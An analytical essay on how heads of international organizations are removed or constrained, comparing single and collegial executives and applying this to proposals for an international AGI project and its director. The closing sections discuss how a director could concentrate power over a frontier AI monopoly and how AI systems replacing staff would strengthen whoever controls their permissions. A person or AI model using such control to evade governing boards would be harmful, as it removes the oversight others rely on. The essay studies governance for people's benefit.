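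Newspapers reported that European officials had offered to let Washington choose the next president if Wolfowitz left soon. On 17 May he announced that he would resign at the end of June, and the directors said they accepted his assurance that he had acted in good faith. Another American, Robert Zoellick, succeeded him. European governments had disliked the choice of Wolfowitz from the start but had accepted it, so he would probably have survived without the scandal. The staff had no vote, but their protests made it harder for the directors to do nothing.

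### Sanctions on international officials, 2025–2026

The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, so it has no vote on the court's officials and no dues to withhold. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. In February 2025 Donald Trump signed an order allowing sanctions that freeze any assets the court's officials have in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them.

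By July 2026 the United States had sanctioned 11 judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court, according to Geo News' *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). On 18 August it also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer. A week earlier, four organizations, including Human Rights Watch, had challenged the sanctions in a US court (Human Rights Watch, *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials*, 2026). Akane had told member states in December 2025 that the judges would never accept pressure over how they interpreted the law (Turan, *US sanctions International Criminal Court's president, official*, 2026).

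The United States also sanctioned Francesca Albanese, an independent expert who reports to the UN on the Palestinian territories. She had warned American companies that she might name them in a report on Israeli human rights violations. The Straits Times' *In Trump's war on global justice* describes her financial hardship and her determination to continue. The sanctions had made officials' lives harder without getting the warrants withdrawn.

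The International Criminal Court's members dismissed its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on 24 July 2026, after a staff member accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. Members decided by 82 votes out of a possible 125 that he had committed serious misconduct, according to Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026). Unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over allegations of sexual misconduct* (2026) said 13 members voted against and 15 abstained.

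Washington had sanctioned Khan and welcomed his removal, but this is poor evidence that its pressure worked. Many of the court's members had publicly defended the court against the sanctions, and they had a separate reason to act against him. His lawyers raise an objection like Bustani's. *War crimes court votes to remove prosecutor Karim Khan* (Alacaci, 2026) reports their statement that three independent judges had found no misconduct established and that Khan could not address the members before they voted. They also objected that members had dropped a separate two-thirds vote on whether misconduct had occurred. A tally of 82 to 13 would easily have met that threshold if only votes for and against had counted.

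### Why attempts succeed or fail

| Head and year | What opponents needed | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, 1950 | One veto in the Security Council | The United States refused to accept anyone else | The Assembly extended his term, but he resigned two years later |
| Boutros-Ghali, 1996 | One veto in the Security Council | African governments eventually named four candidates | He lost the post |
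| Bustani, 2002 | Two-thirds of votes cast | Governments could choose one later | He lost the post |
| Watson, 2002 | More votes for a rival | Pachauri was already standing | He lost the post |
| ElBaradei, 2005 | Just over a third of the nuclear agency's Board | Nobody would stand against him | He kept the post |
| Wolfowitz, 2007 | A majority of shareholders' votes | Washington could choose another American | He resigned |

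Refusing a head another term is usually easier than dismissing one mid-term, because reappointment requires a new decision by governments, while a deadlock over dismissal leaves the head in office. The United States succeeded in having Bustani dismissed from the OPCW mid-term because so many governments abstained, and because they could vote him out without agreeing on his successor.

A rival candidate matters most when the members choose between people. Watson's opponents had one, but governments with doubts about Mohamed ElBaradei had nobody else to vote for. A veto blocks a candidate even when there is no rival, as the permanent members have shown again in the 2026 contest for Secretary-General. But the state using the veto must then find somebody the others will accept.

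An organization's dependence on American money does not reliably predict whether the United States can remove its head. The United States paid between a fifth and a quarter of the regular budget at the UN, the OPCW, the nuclear agency and the ILO, yet it removed two of the four heads and failed with the other two. A threat to withhold money seems to work best when other members do not care enough about the head to cover the loss.

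Public standing helps a head only if opponents need many votes to block or remove them. Boutros-Ghali had the support of 14 of the 15 Security Council members, but the United States vetoed his second term. ElBaradei's reputation helped him because Washington could not stop him alone. Wolfowitz had little goodwill among World Bank staff when he had to explain his partner's pay rise.

### Whether assertive heads are always punished

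Defying a powerful member is risky, but ElBaradei, Robert McNamara and Dag Hammarskjöld each did so and had enough support to keep their jobs.

Being accommodating did not reliably protect a head either. Pleasing one great power could offend another, and a government might simply want someone new. Lie lost Soviet support because he co-operated with the Americans over Korea. Kurt Waldheim seldom confronted the permanent members, but China still blocked his third term in 1981. Even Boutros-Ghali occasionally gave in to American pressure, according to Inter Press Service's *UN Chief Denied Second Term by a Livid US Veto* (2016).

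A government that removes a head also has little control over the next one. The Soviet Union accepted Hammarskjöld after Lie and later tried to force him out too. The United States had preferred Annan to Boutros-Ghali, but in 2004 Annan said the US invasion of Iraq was illegal. Pachauri became a prominent advocate of cutting emissions.

### The heads who restrain themselves

All these cases became public because someone resisted. A head who softens a report or drops a plan to avoid a fight leaves little trace. Suppose 20 heads each consider publishing a finding that would anger a powerful member. Fifteen decide against it, five publish, and one of the five loses the job. Anyone who studied only the open disputes would conclude that four out of five assertive heads keep their jobs, and would miss the fifteen who stayed silent because of the threat.

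The five who published may also have known that they were fairly safe, because they had strong allies or were about to leave. Their survival would then be weak evidence of what would have happened to the others. Some heads leave without a public vote. Mary Robinson, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, left in 2002 and said that American opposition played a part.

Researchers could look for this restraint by comparing early drafts of reports with the published versions, though organizations rarely publish the drafts. They could also compare a head's decisions before and after the last possible reappointment. Gro Harlem Brundtland and Tedros were bold once they no longer needed votes, which is consistent with such restraint, but two people are too few to show how common it is.

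## One head or several

Term limits and threats of removal still leave one person in charge of the secretariat. Governments can instead create a collegial executive, whose members hold executive power jointly and decide by vote or consensus. A member then needs support from others to act, which makes the office harder to abuse but can also delay or block useful decisions.

### The Soviet plan for three secretaries-general

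On 23 September 1960, Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, communist and neutral countries. People called the plan the troika, after a Russian sled pulled by three horses.

The United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960) records Khrushchev's long defence of the plan on 3 October. He said that the communist countries and the neutral countries each had more than a billion of the world's three billion people, yet one man interpreted and carried out every UN decision. He argued that no saints had ever lived on earth and that nobody could be impartial between three such different groups. He admitted that Western governments would understandably distrust a communist Secretary-General, and asked why his own government should trust Dag Hammarskjöld. He also warned that if the UN acquired a permanent army, the lives of millions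 would depend on one person's conscience.

Khrushchev seems to have believed this. He gave Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, much the same explanation in a private conversation that the Wilson Center Digital Archive has published. But *Soviet Plans For New U.N. Chief*, a newspaper report from March 1961, said that Moscow would drop the plan if an African or Asian neutralist replaced Hammarskjöld. If the report was right, the Soviet government objected more to Hammarskjöld himself than to the office he held.

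The plan's main weakness was that all three had to agree. Time's *The Three Horses* described this as a guaranteed Soviet veto at every step. Through its own secretary-general, the Soviet Union could have stopped even an operation that the Security Council or the Assembly had already approved. Khrushchev answered the charge of paralysis by saying that the three would be responsible for reaching wise decisions that respected everyone's interests, but he did not say what would happen if they failed.

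Hammarskjöld replied the same afternoon, in a speech that Spijkers quotes at length in *Hammarskjold's grave and legacy*. He said that if he resigned, the Soviet Union would not accept a single successor and would insist on an arrangement that made "an effective executive" impossible. In his Oxford lecture the following May, he added that the drafters of the Charter had considered and rejected a "Cabinet system". They had also refused to let governments elect the Secretary-General's deputies, because the deputies would then have answered to those governments.

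King Hussein of Jordan called the plan a thinly concealed attempt to destroy the UN, as one might expect from an opponent of communism. The objection of India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, carried more weight because India was neutral and might have gained influence from the plan. Nehru thought the Assembly and the Security Council should set broad policy, but the executive had to make frequent and rapid decisions within it, which it could not do if it pulled in different directions.

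In July 1961 Hammarskjöld also turned down a neutralist proposal for three deputies, one from each bloc, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration*. After his death that September, the Soviet Union dropped its proposal for a three-way veto. The New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped* reported that the Soviet Union would accept one head with three deputies. According to Time, the remaining dispute was whether the new head would have to consult the deputies on every issue. U Thant, who had attacked the troika as a way to weaken the UN, became acting Secretary-General in November and chose his own advisers, including an American and a Soviet official.

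### The arithmetic of agreement

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how organizations choose projects when reviewers make mistakes. Their 1985 paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compares two ways of using two reviewers who each approve a project with probability p. If both must approve it, the project goes ahead with probability p². If either can approve it, the probability is p(2 − p). Requiring both approvals blocks more bad projects but also more good ones. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, finds the same trade-off when committees require more votes to approve a project.

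The general formula for a committee of n members who judge independently, when k votes are enough, is:

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding the terms for every j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Suppose each of five members would approve a harmful act with probability 0.2, and three votes are enough to approve it. The chance of exactly three votes is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1 per cent. Four votes add 0.6 per cent and five votes 0.03 per cent, so the total chance of approval is 5.8 per cent. The table applies the same method to other rules, and to a useful act that each member would approve with probability 0.8.

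| Who must approve | Harmful act goes ahead | Useful act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 20% | 80% |
| Either of two | 36% | 96% |
| Both of two | 4% | 64% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| All of three | 0.8% | 51.2% |

A majority of five approves more useful acts than a single head and blocks more harmful ones. Three people who must all agree block the most harmful acts, but they also block almost half of the useful ones. This is especially damaging in an operation like the one in the Congo, which needed one decision after another. If an operation needs five useful decisions in a row, a majority of five will approve all of them 74 per cent of the time, a single head 33 per cent and a unanimous three 3.5 per cent.

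The probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 are only illustrations, and the majority's advantage depends on members being right more often than wrong. If each member would approve a harmful act with probability 0.6, a majority of five would approve it 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single head.

### How members stop being independent

The formula also assumes that you can't predict one member's vote from another's. This assumption can fail if one government or party picks all the members, because they will probably share the same blind spots. Adding more members will then catch few extra mistakes.

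Shared information has a similar effect. Suppose that three heads who must agree unanimously rely on the same staff report for half their questions and draw the same conclusion from it. On those questions they are no safer than one person, and overall they would approve a harmful act about 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.8 per cent. Whoever controls the report then has much of the power that the three appear to share.

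Members may also vote with the chair out of fear or ambition. If one member always does so, the chance that a majority approves the harmful act rises from 5.8 to 10.4 per cent. If two do, the chair controls three of the five votes and the chance returns to 20 per cent, the same as with a single head. A chair who can dismiss members, assign their work or influence their next job therefore needs to win over only two of them.

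### Experiments with interest rates

Most central banks set interest rates by committee. After serving on the US Federal Reserve's committee, its former vice-chairman Alan Blinder thought that groups were slow to change course. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested this on 100 students, mostly from Princeton, in 20 groups of five.

The students drew from an electronic urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue balls. Before one of the first ten draws, chosen at random, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour, and the students had to say which colour it was. They earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost one point for each draw between the change and their answer. They played some rounds alone and others as a group.

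Groups gave the right answer 89.3 per cent of the time and individuals 84.3 per cent. Groups took an average of 6.6 draws after the change to answer and individuals took 6.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, students steered a simulated economy by setting its interest rate, and the results were very similar.

*Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005) reports a related experiment with 170 students at the London School of Economics. In each round, a student set an interest rate ten times while random shocks hit a simulated economy, and lost points when output or inflation moved away from its target. The students played four rounds alone, eight in committees of five and four more alone. In the committee rounds, the computer used the middle of the five votes.

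The average score was 41 for individuals and 68 for committees. Practice cannot explain the whole difference, because scores fell to 51 when the students went back to playing alone. Part of the difference came from outvoting bad players. The rest seems to have come from watching how others voted, since committees that could talk scored no better (67) than those that could not (69).

A very good head might still match a committee, though it is hard to know in advance who will be that good. Committees scored slightly higher than their best member's average over all the individual rounds, but they did not beat the member who did best in the final rounds.

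In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan repeated the interest-rate experiment at Berkeley and found that groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four.

These experiments are good evidence that groups make fewer mistakes, but they do not test Nehru's objection about speed. Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how much information people needed, and did not time the discussions. A commander whose troops are under fire may not be able to wait through a long meeting as a central bank can.

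The experiments also do not test whether Khrushchev's troika would have worked. Groups that had to be unanimous did about as well as those that used majority rule, but all the students in a group earned the same score, so nobody gained by holding out. The three secretaries-general would have had the backing of governments that wanted different results.

### Colleges that work

The European Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country, who are jointly responsible for its decisions. They can adopt a decision by simple majority, but they seldom vote. In 1994 the European Court of Justice annulled fines on makers of PVC plastic because the Commission had not properly certified the text of its decision. The court held that nobody else could alter the reasons the commissioners had adopted, since all of them were responsible for the decision.

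The European Central Bank has two boards. An Executive Board of six, including the president, runs the bank from day to day. The Governing Council, which sets interest rates, consists of those six and the heads of the national central banks of the euro countries. The national governors take turns voting, each voting member has one vote, and the president gets a second vote only to break a tie. Governors are supposed to judge what the whole euro area needs, and no government may instruct them.

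The International Telecommunication Union, which co-ordinates the world's use of radio, had a college with a narrower task, the International Frequency Registration Board. Governments created it in 1947 with eleven members, and cut it to five in 1965. The members served as "custodians of an international public trust", not as representatives of their countries, and a different member took the chair each year. They examined whether a new transmitter would interfere with existing ones and recorded its frequency. A favourable finding gave a station a claim to protection from interference, but the board could not make anyone switch off a transmitter.

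In 1992 governments replaced the International Telecommunication Union's International Frequency Registration Board with a part-time board that settles disputes and approves procedural rules. A single elected director now runs the office that does the daily technical work. Nehru had suggested roughly this division for the UN, with a group making the rules and one person carrying them out.

### How a chair comes to dominate

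Equal votes do not give members equal influence. The chair usually controls the agenda, sums up the discussion and speaks in public for everyone. The person who enters the votes on a computer can also have extra influence. When Lombardelli and colleagues first tried out their game, they noticed that groups gathered around one machine leaned towards the choice of whoever was typing, so they made the students sit apart.

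Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank from 2011 to 2019, showed how much a chair can do by speaking first. In July 2012, when investors feared that the euro would break up, he said in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve it. The Governing Council had not agreed to this. His colleagues could have disowned the promise, but that would have restarted the panic. In September they approved a programme to buy the bonds of troubled governments, and only Jens Weidmann of the Bundesbank voted against it.

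The promise probably helped to save the euro, and the bank never had to buy a bond under the programme. But in September 2019 Draghi used similar authority in a more doubtful case. He announced new bond purchases although the heads of the German, French and Dutch central banks, among others, opposed them. He held no vote, saying support was broad enough to make one unnecessary, so outsiders could not see how large the minority was.

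The Bank of England publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee votes, which makes it harder for the governor to dominate. Mervyn King, governor from 2003 to 2013, lost several votes and stayed in his job. At the European Commission, by contrast, treaty changes since Delors's time have given the president power over colleagues' portfolios and careers, so commissioners have more reason to defer to the president.

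### Hamilton's objection

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a single executive in 1788, in the seventieth of the *Federalist* essays, which urged Americans to ratify their new constitution. He wrote that one person could act decisively, secretly and quickly. His more original point was that having several executives tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Each can say that the others outvoted him, or that the council was too divided to do better. The public then cannot tell whom to blame or remove.

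In 1999 a committee of independent experts reported fraud and favouritism in several departments of the European Commission. It found, among other things, that Édith Cresson, a French commissioner, had hired her dentist as an adviser. The experts wrote that it was becoming difficult to find anyone with "even the slightest sense of responsibility". Cresson refused to resign. Jacques Santer, the president, could not dismiss her, and the European Parliament could remove only the whole Commission. All twenty commissioners resigned together, including those nobody had accused.

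Hamilton also denied that power was safer with a small council. He argued that a few members could easily combine under "an artful leader", and that together they would have more influence than one person. The same weakness appears in the arithmetic when two of five members follow the chair.

Hamilton was defending a president whom voters could replace and Congress could impeach. Ordinary people don't vote for the head of an international organization, and governments often share the blame for what the head does, so having a single head guarantees less accountability. Publishing individual votes also addresses much of Hamilton's complaint, but in an international body it can expose members to pressure at home. The European Central Bank publishes accounts of its meetings without saying who voted for what, partly to protect national governors from that pressure.

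### Which decisions to share

A single head is better for urgent work that requires many linked decisions, such as running a peacekeeping force, negotiating with a hostile government or managing staff. The mandate should be clear enough for others to judge the head's results, and they should be able to reverse a bad decision before it does much damage.

A college that decides by majority is better than a single head at setting rules, judging whether a country has kept its obligations, and making other decisions that can wait a few days. It is less likely to make an eccentric mistake, and no single member can block it. One person can still prepare its decisions and carry them out.

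Unanimity makes sense only where a wrong approval would be far worse than a missed opportunity. In the table, replacing a majority vote among five people with a unanimous vote among three blocks 5 more of every 100 harmful proposals, but also 43 more of every 100 useful ones. If harmful and useful proposals are equally common, the change is worthwhile only when a harmful act does more than about 8.6 times as much damage as a useful act does good. Launching a nuclear weapon or releasing a dangerous AI system could meet that test, but few of a Secretary-General's ordinary decisions would.

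For any of this to work, the members must be independent of each other and of the governments that chose them, but these aims can conflict. The troika's members would have had little reason to follow one another, but only because each would have answered first to his own country, as a former New Zealand representative at the UN told the New Zealand Press Association in *Creation Of More Blocs*. The European Central Bank comes closer to achieving both aims, because governments cannot reappoint the six members of its Executive Board and the president cannot dismiss them.

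## What proposals for an international AI project say about its director

The choice between one head and several would matter most in an organization with great power and no competitors. Some researchers want governments to create such an organization to develop frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Several states would own or oversee it and ban frontier AI development everywhere else. No such organization exists. People who have designed one have written a lot about which countries should join and how they should share the profits, but much less about its director.

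### Why some people want a single project

The usual argument for a single international project is that a company or country slightly ahead in AI may skip safety work because a rival could overtake it while it does that work. A single project with no rival close behind could stop for months if it needed to. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for merging frontier AI efforts into one highly secure and transparent project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that training the largest systems may soon be too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. He thinks a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or country.

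In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favours a joint project. He argues that it would make it harder for one country to turn AI into a tool of dictatorship. But it might be slow and bureaucratic, and it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

Official steps have been modest. According to The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024), Ursula von der Leyen promised in July 2024 to create a European AI Research Council that would pool resources like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The European Commission later announced RAISE, a scheme to support AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations' *Raise the bar submission* called RAISE promising if designed properly, while an opinion piece in Science|Business argued that the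 Commission's initiatives fell far short of what Europe needed. Neither the council nor RAISE would have a monopoly. The phrase "CERN for AI" also has no settled meaning. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used it for very different things.

### A project run by a contractor

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the most detailed proposal for joint development. It is named after an international satellite organization founded in 1964. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

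The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier AI themselves. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries would get votes. Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on a board of governors.

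The board would make most decisions by simple majority, so the United States, with a majority on the board, could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as letting the United States "call the shots day to day". MacAskill would contract the work of managing researchers and monitoring training runs to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and he describes no executive head.

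The chief executive of the winning company might therefore become the director in practice. That person would manage the researchers, know the most about what the AI could do and choose much of what the board heard about it. The company's own directors would appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Governments could replace the company, but MacAskill gives them no say in who leads it.

Replacing the company could also be difficult. Choosing a contractor is one of the "major decisions" that need two thirds of the votes, and switching to another presumably would be too. If governments could not agree, the existing contractor would probably stay.

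The other major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and what limits to put on the principles it follows. The list does not include starting or pausing a training run, although time to pause is one of the main benefits MacAskill hopes for. The project would follow a safety policy approved by a two-thirds vote, but the American majority or the contractor would still have to judge whether a particular test result called for a pause.

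### Counting the American votes

The United States holds 52 per cent of the shares but could have enough votes to make a major decision without allies, because shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies buy the entire 23 per cent open to outsiders, and the board counts votes over the remaining 77 per cent, the American share of the vote becomes 67.5 per cent (52 ÷ 77), just above two thirds.

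The United States would have exactly two thirds of the votes if 22 of the 23 percentage points carried no vote (52 ÷ 78), so it would need an ally if other governments bought even slightly more than one point. However, the project would sell these shares in stages. If unsold shares carry no votes either, the United States would start with at least 67.5 per cent of the votes, at about the time the board was choosing its first contractor.

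MacAskill also leaves it unclear whether the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing carries votes, since many of those countries would not be members. If it does not, the American share of the votes could reach 77.6 per cent (52 ÷ 67). The board could avoid this by requiring two thirds of all shares, including those without votes. The United States would then need nearly 15 more percentage points from other countries, which would hold at most 25 if companies had bought the rest. MacAskill does not specify whether the two thirds would be counted from all shares or only from those with votes.

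The plan's main protection against American control is a separate rule that two thirds of the founding members must agree to any major decision. Six of the nine would have to consent, so the United States would need five others however many votes it held. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes.

The draft treaty would give the United States 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough to choose the contractor, approve deployment and amend the treaty without any other country's support. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill says he wants "meaningful constraints on US power". A contractor's chief executive could need the support of six governments under the plan but only one under the treaty.

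### How the first Intelsat changed its manager

The original Intelsat's rules did not have this weakness. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in 1964 and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the United States could not make them alone, however large its share became. For some decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that many votes, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

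The day-to-day manager was an American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which Congress had created in 1962. Telecommunications companies and public shareholders each chose six of its 15 directors, and the US president appointed the other three. COMSAT also cast the American votes on the committee that supervised it. The other members therefore could not choose COMSAT's head or outvote the company on the committee.

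European governments had accepted the temporary 1964 agreement partly because it promised a later renegotiation. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and transferred management to Intelsat's own staff over a transition that ended in 1979. Santiago Astrain, a Chilean engineer, led the new staff, first as Secretary General and then as Director General, while COMSAT still did much of the technical work under contract.

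The Board of Governors appointed the Director General, subject to confirmation by an assembly in which each country had one vote. The board could also dismiss the Director General for cause, and did so in December 1986, when it removed Astrain's successor, Richard Colino, over financial irregularities. Colino, who had worked for COMSAT, later went to prison for fraud.

The members took 15 years to replace the American company completely. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, ending five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which gave the United States a reason to accept weaker control later. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to promise to accept weaker control if it expects its lead in AI to grow. The country might also be less willing to keep that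 promise after controlling AGI for five years.

### Directors whom governments would appoint

CERN has had a more conventional arrangement since the 1950s. Each member state has one vote on the CERN Council, which approves the research programme and the budget. The Council can appoint or dismiss the Director-General by a two-thirds majority of its members, and the term is usually five years. No single government can therefore impose a Director-General or protect one whom most of the others want to remove.

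The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* adapts some of this for Europe. A board of member countries would protect the institution's mission, and two boards of independent experts would check its research and its decisions about larger systems. Member countries would keep ultimate control, but programme directors would have wide freedom over research. The plan is meant to help Europe catch up in AI, not to create a world monopoly.

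The clearest rules for the head of an international AI body come from a plan to halt development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would appoint a Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall the appointee.

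The Director-General would run a technical body that tracks AI chips, monitors permitted training and restricts research. The Council could act only unanimously, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Either country could therefore block an appointment, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block the appointment of a Secretary-General. Either could probably also keep in office a Director-General whom the other wanted to recall, since a recall seems to need both countries' votes.

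In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on how much computation developers may use in training, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors monitor, and the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. Either government could therefore end them by doing nothing, whereas Dag Hammarskjöld could keep acting unless governments stopped him.

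Scher and colleagues do not say whether one country could veto an emergency change during the first 30 days, or whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on the 31st. An energetic Director-General might use the second gap to turn a temporary power into a lasting one, but would still be policing a ban rather than commanding the most powerful AI.

### Leaving the director undefined

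Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, but they describe no head, governing council or voting rule. They want staff to be able to abort training at signs of danger and to stop building if a system is not proven safe, but they don't say who would give the order. They also want researchers to be carefully selected and anything leaving the laboratory to be vetted. In most organizations, making these decisions would give a director considerable power.

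A related paper, *Taking control* (2023), promises democratic oversight and says that development would proceed once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. This would give politicians a role in the biggest decision, but they would depend on the consortium's staff for much of the evidence, as the Security Council depended on Mohamed ElBaradei's inspectors.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would instead rely on one or more ordinary AI companies. Investors around the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares in them. Each company's home country would regulate it and could block unsafe products. Bostrom suggests a board that meets more often than usual and has more resources for internal oversight. Under ordinary company law, that board would appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

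Control of the board would depend on how many votes each share carried. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while another class, which founders might hold, carries 1,000. In a company with a million shares, the holders of just 1,000 founder shares would have a million votes against 999,000 for everybody else. A chief executive who held those shares could choose the directors who were supposed to supervise him. Bostrom says his numbers are only examples and that votes should ideally be spread widely.

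| Body or proposal | Who runs it from day to day | Who appoints and dismisses that person | Decisions reserved to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, 2026 | Not specified; a contractor develops the AI | Not specified | Choice of contractor, limits on the AI's principles, deployment, release of weights and treaty changes |
| Intelsat, 1964–1973 | COMSAT | COMSAT's own directors | General policy and fourteen kinds of important decision |
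| Intelsat after 1979 | Director General | Board of Governors, with the assembly confirming appointments | General policy and major investments |
| CERN | Director-General | Council, by two thirds of members | Research programme and budget |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though members enforce the ban on outside development |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft, 2025 | Director-General | United States and China jointly | Policy, budget and special inspections; either country may veto technical decisions |
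| Open Global Investment, 2025 | Company management | Company board, under ordinary company law | Regulation, mainly by the host country |

These research papers may reasonably have left such details to negotiators. But governments in a hurry also leave details vague, and the first director then decides them. The speed of AI development could make this worse. Bostrom expects laws and regulations to fall behind if AI improves very quickly, and thinks more would then depend on the "values and competence" of the people in key positions.

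## How much power the director of an AI monopoly could gather

Nobody has run an international AI monopoly, so there is no direct evidence of how powerful its director would be. Like any other executive head, the director would at first depend on five things: the governments that make the appointment, a mandate, money, staff, and states willing to carry out decisions. AI could weaken some of these dependencies much more than others. The use of AI systems in 2026 shows how much work people already hand over to them, but what one person could do with a far more capable system is still conjecture.

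### Appointment, mandate and money

The appointment process would limit a director's power at first, because several governments would have to agree on one person and would probably avoid anyone who seemed ambitious. Removing the director later could be harder than at other organizations. When Dominique Strauss-Kahn resigned from the IMF in 2011, his deputy ran it for several weeks without much trouble. The member governments of an AI project might not dare to let a deputy take over if only the director and a few colleagues understood what its newest system could do.

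The mandate would include the written rules that the AI follows. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, expect the project's governing board to make the final decision when these rules are unclear. But a board that meets a few times a year cannot settle every unclear case, so the director would settle most of them first, much as Dag Hammarskjöld did with vague resolutions. The director's interpretations could go into the AI's training and change how every copy behaves, whereas Hammarskjöld's changed one mission at a time.

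Money would also constrain a director most at the beginning. In his plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, William MacAskill estimates that on present trends the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. No director could start without money from governments or very large investors. Later the project could sell access to its AI, and as a monopoly it could charge high prices. The World Bank's bond sales gave Robert McNamara some freedom from the Bank's largest shareholder, and sales of AI might give a director more. But governments could still tax the sales, forbid them, or claim the profits.

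### Why OpenAI's board could not remove its chief executive

The best-known attempt to remove the head of a leading AI developer failed because the staff opposed it. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman was one of the board's six members. Three outside members and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to remove him. They had the legal power to do so, and OpenAI's investors had no vote. Greg Brockman, whom the board also removed as chairman that day, resigned from the company.

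Over the weekend the board tried to negotiate with Altman, then appointed a second interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back under a new board, and only one of the four who had dismissed him kept a seat. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal later concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

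Loyalty was only one of the employees' motives. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. The board had also explained so little that staff could not judge its accusation, and they sided with the leader they knew. If they had quit, the board would have been left in charge of an almost empty company.

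Staff can help save a head or weaken one, as they weakened Paul Wolfowitz at the World Bank. They would have less power to do either in an AI monopoly, even if people still did all the work. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft wanted to hire them. A monopoly's researchers could resign or refuse to work, but there would be no other frontier developer to hire them.

### What changes when AI does the work

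If AI systems had been doing most of OpenAI's research in 2023, the employees' threat to quit would have mattered less. The board might then have removed Altman and carried on, provided that the systems took instructions from the board. If they took instructions from Altman, he might have ignored the board without needing 700 employees' signatures. AI that replaces staff therefore strengthens whoever controls the accounts, passwords and permissions that determine whose instructions it follows. In normal times, that person is likely to be the head.

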